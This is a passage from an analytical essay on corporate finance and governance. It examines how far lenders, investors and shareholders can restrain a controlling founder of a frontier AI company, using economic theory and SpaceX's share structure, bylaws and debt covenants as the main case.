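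Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource can also be a small part of an organisation's costs and still be critical, if the organisation can't function without it. Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost of an AI cluster, but the chips are useless without it. The size of an investor's contribution is therefore a poor guide to his power. An investor who provides 5% of the money and is hard to replace may matter more than one who provides 40% and is easy to replace.

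Emerson listed four ways the weaker party can try to escape a dependence. A founder who depends on a lender could build less, find other lenders, make the lender care more about his success, or join with other borrowers so that the lender has nobody else to lend to. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) describes a merger as the most constraining way to manage a dependence, because the company absorbs the source of it. Musk did this with a source of money when he merged xAI with SpaceX.

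Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports Pfeffer and Salancik's theory. Nienhüser judges it well confirmed. Davis and Cobb point out that the studies of mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for individual companies. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) addresses the complaint that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. The theory is more useful for identifying who might have power over a founder than for measuring how much they have.

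### Control that passes to the investor when results are bad

An investor can also get power from a contract. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) is about a founder with no money and a rich investor. The investor cares only about money, while the founder also cares about other things, such as running the company. No contract can specify every future decision, so the two must agree on who will decide. Aghion and Bolton found that it can be best for this to depend on how the company is doing.

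In an invented example, a founder needs $85 million and a fund provides all of it. The fund will receive all the money the company makes, and the founder values staying in charge at $30 million. After a year, they must continue or sell the company.

| Results after a year | Money if they continue | Money if they sell |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $95 million | $100 million |
| Bad | $40 million | $80 million |

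The founder always wants to continue and the fund always wants to sell. Counting both the money and the $30 million that continuing is worth to the founder, continuing is better after good results ($125 million against $100 million) and selling is better after bad ones ($80 million against $70 million). Letting the founder decide after good results and the fund decide after bad ones gives the better outcome each time. If good and bad results are equally likely, the fund expects $87.5 million, enough to justify investing.

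If the founder always made the decision, the fund would have to pay him at least $30 million to agree to a sale after bad results. The fund would then expect at most $72.5 million, so it wouldn't invest. If the fund always made the decision, it would sell the company even though continuing would be worth more to the two of them combined. The founder would pay the fund the missing $5 million, but he has no money.

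Yerramilli (2011) found that the best contract can be one that lets a manager stay in control only if early results are good. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002) shows that Aghion and Bolton's main result needs an additional condition, so such contracts aren't always best.

The theory is less reassuring when the founder is a billionaire with an AI company, for two reasons. He can use his own money to pay an investor to let him continue. And a contract like this restrains him only when the company does badly. If his AI systems became capable enough to give him great power over other people, they would probably also earn a lot of money, so control would never pass to the investor.

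### Having to ask again

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) is about managers with too much cash. A company that pays for projects from its own profits avoids the scrutiny that comes with raising money. A fast-growing company without spare cash must return to investors regularly, and each time they can examine its managers and plans before deciding what to pay for its shares or debt.

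Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, the companies had far more cash than good projects to spend it on. They kept spending heavily on exploration even though the average return was below what investors could have earned elsewhere, and some bought retailers and makers of office equipment. Jensen cites a study of 1975 to 1981, which found that oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration spending. Investors disliked the spending, but the managers didn't need their money. Companies cut back after a takeover or because they feared one, but a founder with most of the votes doesn't have to fear a takeover.

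AI companies that spend more than they earn are closer to Jensen's fast-growing company. Suppose a founder needs $20 billion a year for five years. Investors who give him the whole $100 billion at the start judge him only once. Giving him the same total in yearly installments lets them refuse four more times, which gives them more power over him.

But investors have this power only if they are willing to say no. xAI's investors paid a higher price at each share sale, so its repeated need for money put little visible pressure on Musk. The investors in Jensen's account also judge whether a project will make money, so they may eagerly fund a dangerous AI project if they expect it to be profitable.

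### Bargaining after the money is spent

An investor's position changes once the founder has spent the money. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991 working paper, published 1994) starts from the fact that a founder can always walk away. Nobody can legally agree to enslave himself to a firm in exchange for funding, as Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014) note in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management*. If the founder leaves or stops paying, the lender can take the equipment, but it may be worth much less without him.

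In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a project earns 10 in each of two years and its equipment has no resale value. The founder has promised to pay the lender 8 each year. After the first payment, he threatens to leave. The lender would get nothing from selling the equipment, so the two bargain over the second year's 10. If they have equal bargaining power, they split it, and the lender accepts 5 instead of 8. If the lender could have sold the equipment for 6, it would have refused anything less.

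More generally, let L be what the lender could get by taking and reselling the equipment, and R what the project will still earn with the founder in charge. The lender can count on the larger of L and ½R, whatever the terms of the contract. A sensible lender therefore keeps the debt from rising above that amount by lending less, or by asking for faster repayment if the equipment loses value quickly. As a result, some good projects get no loan.

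In the model, everyone knows in advance what the project will earn and what its equipment will sell for. Real lenders can be wrong about both, and one that overestimates the resale value may be owed more than it can make the founder repay. Hart and Moore also note that a large group of lenders could be tougher than one, since each might refuse to forgive any debt. The founder would then have more reason to pay, but the lenders might close a project even when keeping it open would be better for everyone.

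### Five questions

These theories suggest five questions to ask about anyone who supplies an owner with money, chips or anything else he needs.

1. **What right or resource does the party hold?** It might be cash, a vote, a claim on the chips or the power to demand early repayment. A supplier whom the law or a contract obliges to deliver has little to threaten the owner with.
2. **Can the owner replace it?** He might find another lender, use his own fortune or manage with less. What matters is how long this would take and what it would cost.
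3. **Can the party afford to use it?** A lender that would lose billions by closing the company will hesitate.
4. **Does it care about the owner's conduct, or only about being paid?** An investor who cares only about money has no reason to stop profitable conduct, however much it harms others.
5. **When does its power lapse?** It may end when the founder receives the money, when he repays it, or when the company earns enough to stop asking.

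A party isn't a check on conduct it doesn't object to, even if it holds a strong right that the owner can't replace and it can bear the consequences of using that right. Whether a party is a check also changes over time and with market conditions.

### A lender that pays for half a cluster

Suppose a founder wants to build a one-gigawatt cluster for $44 billion, the typical price according to Epoch AI. He pays $22 billion himself and borrows the rest from one lender. He must repay $4.4 billion a year for five years, plus interest. If he misses a payment or breaks certain other promises in the loan contract, the lender can take the cluster.

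Before signing the loan, the lender can refuse for almost any reason and lose only the profit it expected to make. It can ask for a great deal, including a smaller cluster or a seat on the board, if no one else will lend the founder $22 billion, but for little if other lenders are waiting.

The order of payment also matters. If the founder spends his $22 billion first, he will at some point own a half-built cluster and need the lender's money to finish it. The lender is then in an even stronger position than before they signed, because he has spent his money and the lender still has its own. It can use that position only if the contract lets it withhold the money, for example because he has broken a promise. If the lender pays first, it takes on more of the risk.

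Two years after the cluster opens, the founder still owes $13.2 billion. Suppose demand for AI has fallen, so that the lender could resell the cluster for only $10 billion, while the founder could earn another $18 billion by running it. The lender now needs him to stay in business, because if he threatens to stop paying, it must either take the cluster and lose $3.2 billion or accept less than he owes. Under Hart and Moore's rule, the lender can count on the larger of the $10 billion resale value and half of the founder's $18 billion, so he could bargain the debt down to about $10 billion.

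| Question | Before the lender pays | Two years after opening, in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| What does it hold? | $22 billion that it is free to refuse | A claim on the cluster if he breaks the contract |
| Can he replace it? | Only if others would lend as much | He already has the cluster, but would struggle to refinance the debt |
| Can it afford to act? | Yes, it gives up only expected profit | Only by losing about $3.2 billion |
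| Does it care about his conduct? | Mainly about repayment | Mainly about repayment |
| When does its power lapse? | When it hands over the last of the money | When he has repaid the loan |

If chips are scarce instead, the lender might be able to resell the cluster for $25 billion. It could then take the cluster without losing anything, so its threat to do so would be much more believable. The founder could also replace the lender more easily, because others would lend $13.2 billion against a cluster worth $25 billion. In either market, the lender has no right to take the cluster as long as the founder keeps paying and keeps his other promises.

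A shorter loan would preserve more of the lender's power. If the founder had to renew the loan every year, the lender could refuse each time, though in a slump it might renew just to avoid a loss. The example shows only what lenders could gain or lose by using such powers, so we would need evidence to know how far real lenders use them.

### Stopping the spending and controlling the AI

Even a lender with a strong veto may have no say over what the founder does with his AI. If the lender refuses to pay for its half of the cluster, the founder might build half a gigawatt instead of one, but he can still decide what the model is trained to do, whose instructions it follows, and which customers or governments may use it.

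In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart explains that the owner of an asset holds the "residual control rights" over it, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A loan contract may limit how much more the company can borrow and require it to insure the chips. If the contract doesn't mention what the model may do, the company decides.

A financier can interrupt the building of a cluster because it takes many payments over months or years. But a founder can change a model's instructions in an afternoon, at almost no cost and without asking anyone for money. Outsiders may not find out, especially if the company uses the model only internally.

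A financier could try to write limits on use into the contract, such as a ban on using the model to influence elections. The financier would then need a way to detect a breach and a penalty that the founder feared. The usual penalty is early repayment, which a very rich founder might be able to afford. Taking the cluster would be a harsher penalty, but a trained model is a file that the company can copy to other computers, so the founder could still run it, though on fewer chips.

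Control over spending does have some effect on use. A founder with fewer chips can train less capable models and run fewer copies of them. If training a dangerous system took ten gigawatts and financiers stopped him at two, they would have prevented its misuse without discussing it. They might also object to a use that threatened their own money, such as one that could get the company sued or shut down by a government. They would have much less reason to object to harming people who can't sue or retaliate.

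### Fewer competitors

The high cost of a cluster may force a person who can't pay for it alone to share ownership, but it also keeps people who can't raise the money at all from building a frontier AI company. The cost could therefore prevent sole ownership while reducing the number of people who control frontier AI.

Hart and Moore's theory suggests that borrowing does little to even things out, because a founder's own wealth limits how much he can borrow. If a project costs K per unit of capacity and lenders will provide at most M per unit, the founder must supply the rest. With wealth w, he can build w/(K − M) units. Suppose a gigawatt costs $44 billion and lenders will provide $22 billion of it:

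- A founder with $220 billion to spend can build ten gigawatts.
- One with $22 billion can build one.
- One with $2.2 billion can build a tenth of a gigawatt, far too little to compete with the other two.

If lenders raised their lending to $33 billion per gigawatt, each founder could build twice as much capacity, but the richest could still build ten times as much as the second and a hundred times as much as the third.

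The formula leaves out money from selling shares, which can take the place of a personal fortune. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier this way, without a founder who could pay for it. But only a few companies can attract investment on that scale, and a newcomer would have to persuade investors who could buy shares in an established leader instead.

The loss of competitors matters because they can restrain an owner without a contract with him. They give customers and employees somewhere else to go, and a rival with equally capable AI may be able to resist him. Investors can do neither, though they may have votes or vetoes.

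Having fewer companies also changes the bargaining between founders and investors. By Emerson's reasoning, an investor who wants a stake in frontier AI depends more on each company when there are only five to choose from. Founders also depend more on each investor, because few can supply tens of billions of dollars. Founders have the advantage when many investors compete to fund a handful of companies, but lose it if investors become scarce.

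## What shareholders can do to a controlling founder

SpaceX's outside shareholders own more than half of the company, but neither they nor the board can dismiss Musk. The shareholders can still sell their shares, refuse to buy new ones, complain in public and sometimes sue. Whether any of this restrains Musk depends on how much it can harm him.

### Choosing and removing directors

SpaceX's ten-vote shares, called Class B, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. SpaceX expected to have eight directors at its listing, which gave the class five seats. Those seats went to Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, Gracias of Valor, the Google executive Donald Harrison and the investor Luke Nosek. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats, but Musk has most of those votes too, so he can choose the whole board.

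Before the listing, Musk held 85.1% of all votes and 93.6% of the ten-vote class, according to Stacker. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts his share of the votes after the listing at 82.3%, counting the extra shares the banks bought. That figure uses share counts from the end of March, while the May counts give about 83.5%. The charter SpaceX filed after the listing, its *Restated Certificate of Formation*, authorises only 5.325 billion ten-vote shares, 371 million fewer than the number projected in Amendment No. 2. Even if Musk had converted 371 million of his own ten-vote shares into one-vote shares, he would still have about 81% of the votes.

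The ten-vote class elects most of the directors as long as a single ten-vote share exists, which gives it more power over the board than its votes alone would. SpaceX can issue new ten-vote shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities that the charter permits, so nobody else can buy a majority of the class from the company. Musk would keep his majority of the class even if he sold every ten-vote share he fully owns.

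Most boards can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's did with Altman in 2023. At SpaceX, only holders of a majority of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so directors who lost confidence in him would need his own votes to do it. He could replace the Class B directors at any time, for any reason, by signing a document, without a meeting. Other shareholders can call a special meeting only if they hold half of the stock. Even if that rule counts shares rather than votes, they would need about nine-tenths of the shares Musk doesn't hold.

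Despite its general rule on pledges, the charter also lets Musk borrow against his ten-vote shares without losing their extra votes, as long as the loan is genuine and he can still vote the shares. He would lose the extra votes only if the lender seized the shares.

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, but it exempts companies where one person controls the election of the board. SpaceX planned to use some of these exemptions, but it still counted five of its eight directors as independent. Two of the five, Harrison and Nosek, hold Class B seats, and Nasdaq's definition of independence allows a director to owe his seat to Musk.

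### Going to court

A shareholder who thinks directors have harmed the company can sue them on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. In many companies, a tiny holding is enough. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Musk's pay package, and in January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled the package, then worth about $56 billion. Two weeks later, SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas. Delaware's supreme court restored the pay package in December 2025.

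Texas now lets listed companies require a much larger holding, and SpaceX chose the maximum, 3% of all its shares. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the listing price and about $57 billion on 2 December, more than the typical cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Buyers of more than 60% of the shares sold in the listing would have to combine their holdings to reach 3%.

Valor's funds would qualify if they have kept the shares they held before the listing, and Alphabet, a shareholder since 2015, probably qualifies as well. But a lawsuit could damage their business with SpaceX, since Valor leases chips to it and Alphabet rents computing from it. Valor's founder and an Alphabet executive also sit on SpaceX's board.

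A shareholder with enough stock would still have a hard case to prove. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and in the company's interest. To win, the shareholder must prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A director's personal interest in a deal is not enough on its own.

Shareholders who sue over their own losses don't need to own 3% of the shares, but SpaceX's bylaws require them to sue individually, in the Texas Business Court and without a jury. If a court refuses to send a case there, the shareholder must go to private arbitration in Houston. If courts reject the arbitration rule too, the case goes to a federal court in Houston.

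The ban on class actions probably matters most to small investors. If a false statement cost 100,000 shareholders $2,000 each, they would have a $200 million claim as a class and could easily find lawyers to take it. An investor suing alone would probably spend far more than $2,000, so most wouldn't sue. In arbitration, if shareholders bring more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait until it is over.

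The bylaws also make it hard to put a proposal to a shareholder vote, such as one asking SpaceX to publish safety tests of its AI. The proposer must own a minimum stake, which SpaceX gives as 3% of the voting shares (about $53 billion) in its list of risks, but as either 3% or $1 million of shares in its summary of the bylaws. Many investors could meet the $1 million minimum. In both versions, the proposer must also hold the shares for at least six months before the meeting and solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have only about 18% of the votes, so the proposer must ask Musk for his support.

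### Untested rules and federal duties

Courts may still strike down some of these rules. A federal district court has upheld the 3% threshold for derivative suits at another Texas company, but nobody had challenged the rule on shareholder proposals in court when SpaceX published its June prospectus. SpaceX admits that courts may reject its arbitration rule or its ban on class actions.

SpaceX's choice of the Texas court may also be unenforceable for some claims. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over claims brought under it. SpaceX argues that investors can waive this and agree to use the Texas court, but acknowledges that its position is untested.

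Whatever the courts decide, SpaceX and Musk must still obey the federal rules against misleading investors. The bylaws may change where investors enforce these duties, but investors can't waive the duties themselves. The bylaws also don't bind the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which in 2018 accused Musk of misleading investors with posts about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the accusation, paid $20 million and gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years. At SpaceX, shareholders could not remove him as chairman without his own votes.

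Investors have also won against Musk in court without the regulator's help. In March 2026, the jury in a class action for people who sold Twitter securities between May and October 2022 found that two statements he made that May, while his purchase of Twitter was pending, broke the federal rules. Musk was still contesting the judgment when SpaceX published its prospectus. SpaceX's bylaws, if courts enforce them, would prevent its own shareholders from bringing a similar class action.

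These federal duties mainly concern what SpaceX and Musk tell investors. They place few limits on what he does with the company's AI.

### Selling shares and refusing to buy more

Shareholders who dislike Musk's plans can sell their shares, but that takes no money away from SpaceX. Selling affects the company only by lowering its share price, so it must issue more shares to buy another company or pay employees. At the August low of $108.27, buying Cursor would take about 555 million shares, almost 30% more than at $140. The extra shares would shrink existing shareholders' stakes but reduce Musk's voting power by less than 0.2 percentage points.

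If a company needs to sell new shares, shareholders can restrain it by refusing to buy them. But SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough to cover more than five quarters of capital expenditure at the second-quarter rate. The bonds it sold in June had an average maturity of 11.7 years, according to LongPort's *SpaceX (Trans)*. A refusal would therefore have had little effect until the cash ran down and lenders became reluctant.

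Investors who bought shares at the listing also could not control how SpaceX spent their money. Fortune (2026) reported in early June that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds to debts and a purchase of radio spectrum from EchoStar, leaving less than $18 billion for AI. SpaceX then spent almost that much on AI data centres and equipment in the third quarter alone.

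Investors can also write to directors, criticise them in public and vote against them. A large protest vote might embarrass a director who cares about his reputation elsewhere, but Musk could re-elect him even if every other shareholder voted against him.

### Spending after the fall in August

Investors objected to Musk's AI spending soon after SpaceX listed. Its shares fell by as much as 11% after it reported second-quarter results on 4 August. Capital expenditure had risen from $10.1 billion in the first quarter to $18.4 billion in the second. Analysts had expected $13.2 billion, and the AI portion was more than double what they had forecast for it (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*). The shares dropped below their listing price, and The Next Web reports that traders betting on a further fall had borrowed and sold about 35% of the shares available for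 trading.

Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told investors to expect similar capital spending in each of the next two quarters, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *SpaceX shares sink after execs promise more spending* reports that executives told them to expect the same or more, and argued that new AI equipment earns back its cost within a year.

Johnsen's guidance implied spending of about $37 billion over the third and fourth quarters. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third and planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). The total would be roughly 50% to 60% above the guidance.

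Analysts changed their forecasts to match the company's plans. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that they sharply raised their estimates of earnings and capital expenditure after the August results. By October, *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (Financial Express, 2026) reports, third-quarter spending was in line with expectations. The shares rose after the results. AI revenue had nearly tripled in one quarter, from $2.6 billion to $7.6 billion. Sriram attributes most of the third-quarter figure to renting out computing capacity.

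The fall in SpaceX's share price in August was a weak test of what shareholders can do. SpaceX had plenty of cash, and its revenue soon gave investors a reason to accept the spending. The approaching end of the first lock-up also helped push the price down, so not every seller was objecting to the AI plans. Musk might respond differently to a longer fall if SpaceX were short of money. Zuckerberg, who also controls his company's votes, cut 11,000 jobs at Meta and trimmed its planned capital spending in November 2022, after its shares had lost more than two-thirds of their value that year.

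Still, Musk had lost roughly $550 billion on paper by early August, and he went on to spend more. Investors had also complained about the return on the spending, and their complaints faded when customers began to pay.

### Tesla's vote on xAI

Tesla has only one class of voting shares, so its shareholders should have more influence over Musk. On 6 November 2025 they voted on a shareholder's proposal that the board authorise an investment in xAI. The vote was advisory, and the board made no recommendation.

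| Vote | Number of votes | Portion including abstentions | Portion excluding abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1.06 billion | 43% | 54% |
| Against | 0.92 billion | 37% | 46% |
| Abstained | 0.47 billion | 19% | Not counted |

Under Tesla's bylaws, an abstention counts as a vote against a proposal of this kind, so the proposal needed more than half of about 2.45 billion votes. It fell about 165 million short.

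Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI in January 2026, even though a shareholder vote on a proposal to invest had failed under the company's own rule. The board had the legal power to invest without asking shareholders, and it could argue that more of them had voted for the idea than against it.

In June 2024 a Cleveland pension fund and two other Tesla shareholders brought a derivative suit in Delaware, claiming that Musk had harmed Tesla by founding a competing AI company, xAI, and diverting staff and chips to it. In May 2025 Tesla, by then a Texas company, began requiring shareholders to hold at least 3% of its stock to bring a new derivative suit (Tesla 2025), the same threshold SpaceX later chose. At Tesla's value in late November 2026, 3% was worth about $47 billion.

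In January 2024, Musk wrote that he would prefer to build AI and robotics products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. This gave him leverage over shareholders who expected much of Tesla's future profit to come from those products. At the November 2025 meeting, more than 75% of the votes backed a pay package that could raise his stake to about that level.

SpaceX's shareholders are in a similar position. The charter lets Musk own and run businesses that compete with SpaceX, and the company tells investors that it depends heavily on him. Even if shareholders forced him to change course, he could take his next AI project elsewhere.

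### Evidence from other companies with unequal votes

A founder with most of the votes but a minority of the shares bears only part of the loss when his decisions lower the company's value. Suppose he owns 38% and favours a project that would lower that value by $10 billion. His shares would lose $3.8 billion. If the prestige or power he gains from the project is worth $5 billion to him, he has a reason to go ahead, even though the other shareholders would lose $6.2 billion.

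*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) looked for this effect in US companies with dual-class shares between 1995 and 2002. These companies made up about 6% of listed companies. On average, their directors and executives had about 60% of the votes but only 40% of the cash-flow rights, and this gap made it possible to estimate the effect of each separately. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when these insiders had more of the cash-flow rights, and less when they had more of the votes.

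Companies that choose unequal votes may differ from others in ways that also affect their value. The economists therefore used characteristics that predict a dual-class structure but shouldn't affect later value directly, such as whether the company was named after a person. The estimates were similar, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that the wider the gap between insiders' voting rights and cash-flow rights, the more chief executives were paid, the more often they made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value, and the less capital expenditure added to the company's value. This gives SpaceX's shareholders a reason to worry about its spending on clusters, though few companies in the study resembled SpaceX.

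Unequal votes may do more good when a company is young. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from their listing onwards. The dual-class companies began with higher valuations, but the advantage disappeared after about six to nine years. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that such structures should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. SpaceX's ten-vote shares carry the right to elect most of the board, and that right has no such time limit.

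Founders defend their control by arguing that investors lose patience with projects that take years to pay off. Page and Brin made this argument in a letter to investors when Google listed in 2004. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) add that a founder may see value in a project that he can't prove to investors until he has finished it. Investors may then do better leaving him in control, even though they risk backing a bad idea.

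Jordan, Kim and Liu (2016) found some support for this defence. Dual-class companies had faster sales growth and spent more on research than similar single-class companies, and unequal voting rights tended to raise the value of fast-growing companies. SpaceX's third quarter also fits the argument. If the investors who sold in August could have forced Musk to spend less, SpaceX might have had less computing capacity to rent out when customers wanted it.

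But secure voting control protects whatever project the founder prefers, including a harmful one. These studies measure effects on shareholders, so they help little in judging whether a controlling founder is more dangerous to everyone else.

### The five questions for shareholders

Existing SpaceX shareholders have different powers from investors whom the company asks to buy new shares, so the table separates the two groups.

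| Question | Existing outside shareholders | Investors asked to buy new shares |
|---|---|---|
| What do they hold? | Less than a fifth of the votes, shares they can sell and limited rights to sue | Cash that they are free to refuse |
| Can Musk replace it? | He doesn't need their votes | Usually, with debt, cash reserves or revenue from customers |
| Can they afford to use it? | Small holders can sell cheaply, but a large fund would lower the price of the shares it was selling | Yes, they give up only the profit they might have made |
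| Do they care about his conduct? | Mainly about its effect on the share price | Mainly about the return they expect |
| When does their power lapse? | Most of it lapsed when SpaceX received the money for the shares | When they pay, until SpaceX needs to sell shares again |

Tesla's shareholders currently have more power than either group, because Musk can't approve the proposed merger with SpaceX without them. They can reject it or hold out for better terms, but they would lose this leverage once the merger went through, since a merger paid for in one-vote shares would probably leave them with less than a fifth of the votes in the combined company.

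## What lenders can do

SpaceX's lenders have no votes, but unlike its shareholders, they can sometimes demand their money back. How much this restrains Musk depends on what his companies have promised their lenders, how much they owe, and how easily they could repay the debt or borrow elsewhere.

### When a company breaks a covenant

Some covenants forbid particular acts, such as selling a major business. Others set a financial limit that the company must meet every quarter, and a company can break one of these simply because its earnings fall. Suppose a loan contract limits debt to 3.75 times yearly earnings. A company that owes $22 billion and earns $6 billion is just inside the limit, at about 3.7 times. If its earnings fall to $5 billion, the ratio rises to 4.4 and it breaks the covenant, even if it has borrowed nothing more and made every payment on time.

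If a company breaches its loan contract, the lenders can usually demand the whole loan at once and withhold any further money they promised. They rarely want to do this, because a company that can't repay may go bankrupt. Instead they use the threat to bargain. They may forgive the breach in exchange for a fee, a higher interest rate, collateral, or new limits on spending and acquisitions. They may also press for a change of management, although loan contracts seldom let them choose managers.

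### SpaceX's limit on debt

SpaceX accepted a quarterly limit of this kind in March 2026, when it took out its $20 billion bridge loan. Under the terms SpaceX disclosed, its debt minus 85% of its unrestricted cash may not exceed 3.75 times its yearly EBITDA, as the contract defines it. The limit rises to 4.25 times for a year after a qualifying acquisition of at least $1 billion. The contract also bars SpaceX from disposing of Starlink or other major businesses, which keeps the satellite income in the company that owes the banks.

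SpaceX has probably repaid the bridge loan in full with the proceeds of its June bonds, as it announced it would (SpaceX 2026). Even without the bonds, the contract would have required SpaceX to put the proceeds of its listing toward the loan within six months, by December.

The debt limit still applies even though the loan has ended, because in March the banks changed the terms of SpaceX's revolving credit facility to match those of the bridge loan. The facility lets SpaceX borrow, repay and borrow again up to a set amount. In May the banks raised that amount to $5 billion and extended the facility to 2031.

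At the end of March the limit was fairly tight. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion and had $15.9 billion in cash. Subtracting 85% of the cash from the debt leaves $15.7 billion, about 2.6 times its adjusted EBITDA of $6.0 billion over the previous twelve months. SpaceX could have borrowed and spent a little under $7 billion more before reaching the limit.

The listing gave SpaceX far more financial room, though sources disagree about how much cash it had at the end of September. Teslarati reported roughly $90 billion, including securities. finanzen.at's *SpaceX Just Raised Another $32 Billion to Fund Its AI Build-Out* (2026) gives $51 billion in cash and equivalents. That figure may exclude securities, or it may come from misreading Hargreaves Lansdown's figure, which was also $51 billion but net of debts and leases. The difference between Teslarati's and Hargreaves Lansdown's figures implies about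 $39 billion in debts and leases.

| | If $90 billion counts as cash | If $51 billion counts as cash |
|---|---|---|
| Debts and leases | $39 billion | $39 billion |
| Minus 85% of cash | $76.5 billion | $43.4 billion |
| Net debt | −$37.5 billion | −$4.4 billion |
| Highest net debt allowed (3.75 × $6.0 billion) | $22.4 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Room left | $60 billion | $27 billion |

The table still uses SpaceX's published adjusted EBITDA for the year to March, which may differ from earnings as the contract defines them. The figure is probably too low by now, since AI revenue nearly tripled in the third quarter. Each extra $1 billion of yearly earnings adds $3.75 billion of room under the limit. The limit is therefore loosest when the AI business is doing well, as one would expect from Aghion and Bolton's theory.

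The chip financing that SpaceX arranged in November could use up much of this borrowing room. If the full $44 billion counted as debt, the room would shrink to $16 billion under the higher cash figure. Under the lower cash figure, SpaceX would need yearly earnings of about $10.6 billion to stay within the limit. Whether the chip leases count depends on how the contract defines debt, and that isn't clear from SpaceX's summary of the terms.

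Shareholders' money did the most to free SpaceX from this limit. The $85.7 billion from the listing added about $73 billion of room under the 85% rule for as long as it remained unspent. Musk gave the new shareholders about 1% of the votes in return, and their money also reduced his lenders' power over him.

Even a breach might do SpaceX little harm. At the end of March, it had not drawn on the revolving facility. If that is still true, the banks could only withdraw the $5 billion, which would cover about twelve days of SpaceX's planned fourth-quarter capital spending. SpaceX could also cancel the facility. Tesla ended an undrawn $5 billion facility in September without paying a penalty, according to Fakti.bg's *Tesla secures $30 billion in credit lines* (2026).

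When SpaceX took out the bridge loan, the lenders on its revolving facility waived "certain specified defaults", according to the registration statement. The statement doesn't describe the defaults, and they may have been minor. SpaceX had drawn nothing on the facility, so the lenders risked little by waiving them.

Some banks also had other business with SpaceX to protect. Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* names Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley as the group behind the bridge loan. All five also helped sell SpaceX's shares in the listing. Banks earn fees for this work, so a bank that hopes to work on the next share or bond sale has a reason not to quarrel with the company over a covenant.

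### How companies behave after a breach

Lenders change how ordinary companies behave. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, studied US companies whose loans set a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. They compared companies that barely broke the minimum with companies that barely met it. These groups should be much alike in other ways, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the lenders. Capital investment fell by about 13% after a breach, mostly at companies where lenders had more reason to distrust the managers or knew less about the business.

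*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) examines the regulatory filings of US non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, 10% to 20% of them reported breaking a financial covenant. After a breach, companies made fewer acquisitions, cut capital spending, reduced their debts and paid less to shareholders, and their chief executives were more likely to leave. Lenders wrote stricter limits into the amended contracts, and the chief executives' departures suggest that they also used informal pressure. On average, the companies' operating results and share prices then improved.

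Lenders probably wouldn't have the same effect on management at SpaceX. Lenders who want a new chief executive normally have to persuade the board, and SpaceX's board can't remove Musk without his votes. Lenders could make his departure a condition of a waiver, but he would have to agree.

The effect on spending could carry over, because a founder who can't repay a loan has to listen to the lender however many votes he has. But SpaceX could repay its banks easily, unlike many companies in these studies. The average effect was also modest by the standards of AI spending. If SpaceX had cut its third-quarter AI capital expenditure by 13%, it would still have spent $14.3 billion. A company close to bankruptcy might have to cut much more.

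### Clauses that protect Musk's control

Lenders choose a borrower partly for the people who run it, so a change-of-control clause lets them demand repayment, or end a commitment to lend, if someone else takes over. The contract usually lists "permitted holders", people and entities whose control doesn't count as a change. If a founder and the companies he controls are permitted holders, he can move the borrower from one of his companies to another without asking the lenders.

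xAI's debt reportedly worked this way when SpaceX bought the company. Teslarati reports that the merger did not count as a change of control under xAI's debt agreements, so lenders could not demand repayment. It cites Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, who thought SpaceX might have qualified as a permitted holder. Nobody had much reason to test this in court. Morgan Stanley told the lenders that they would get all their money back, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*, and SpaceX repaid them the following month.

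*SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), based on a full reading of SpaceX's revolving facility, bridge loan and bond contract, reports that these contracts also place few restrictions on Musk. Under the revolving facility, control changes if an outsider gets 35% of the votes. An outsider who bought every one-vote share, including Musk's, would have only about 13%, so the clause could matter only if Musk gave up a great many of his ten-vote shares. SpaceX may also merge with any company as long as SpaceX survives the merger.

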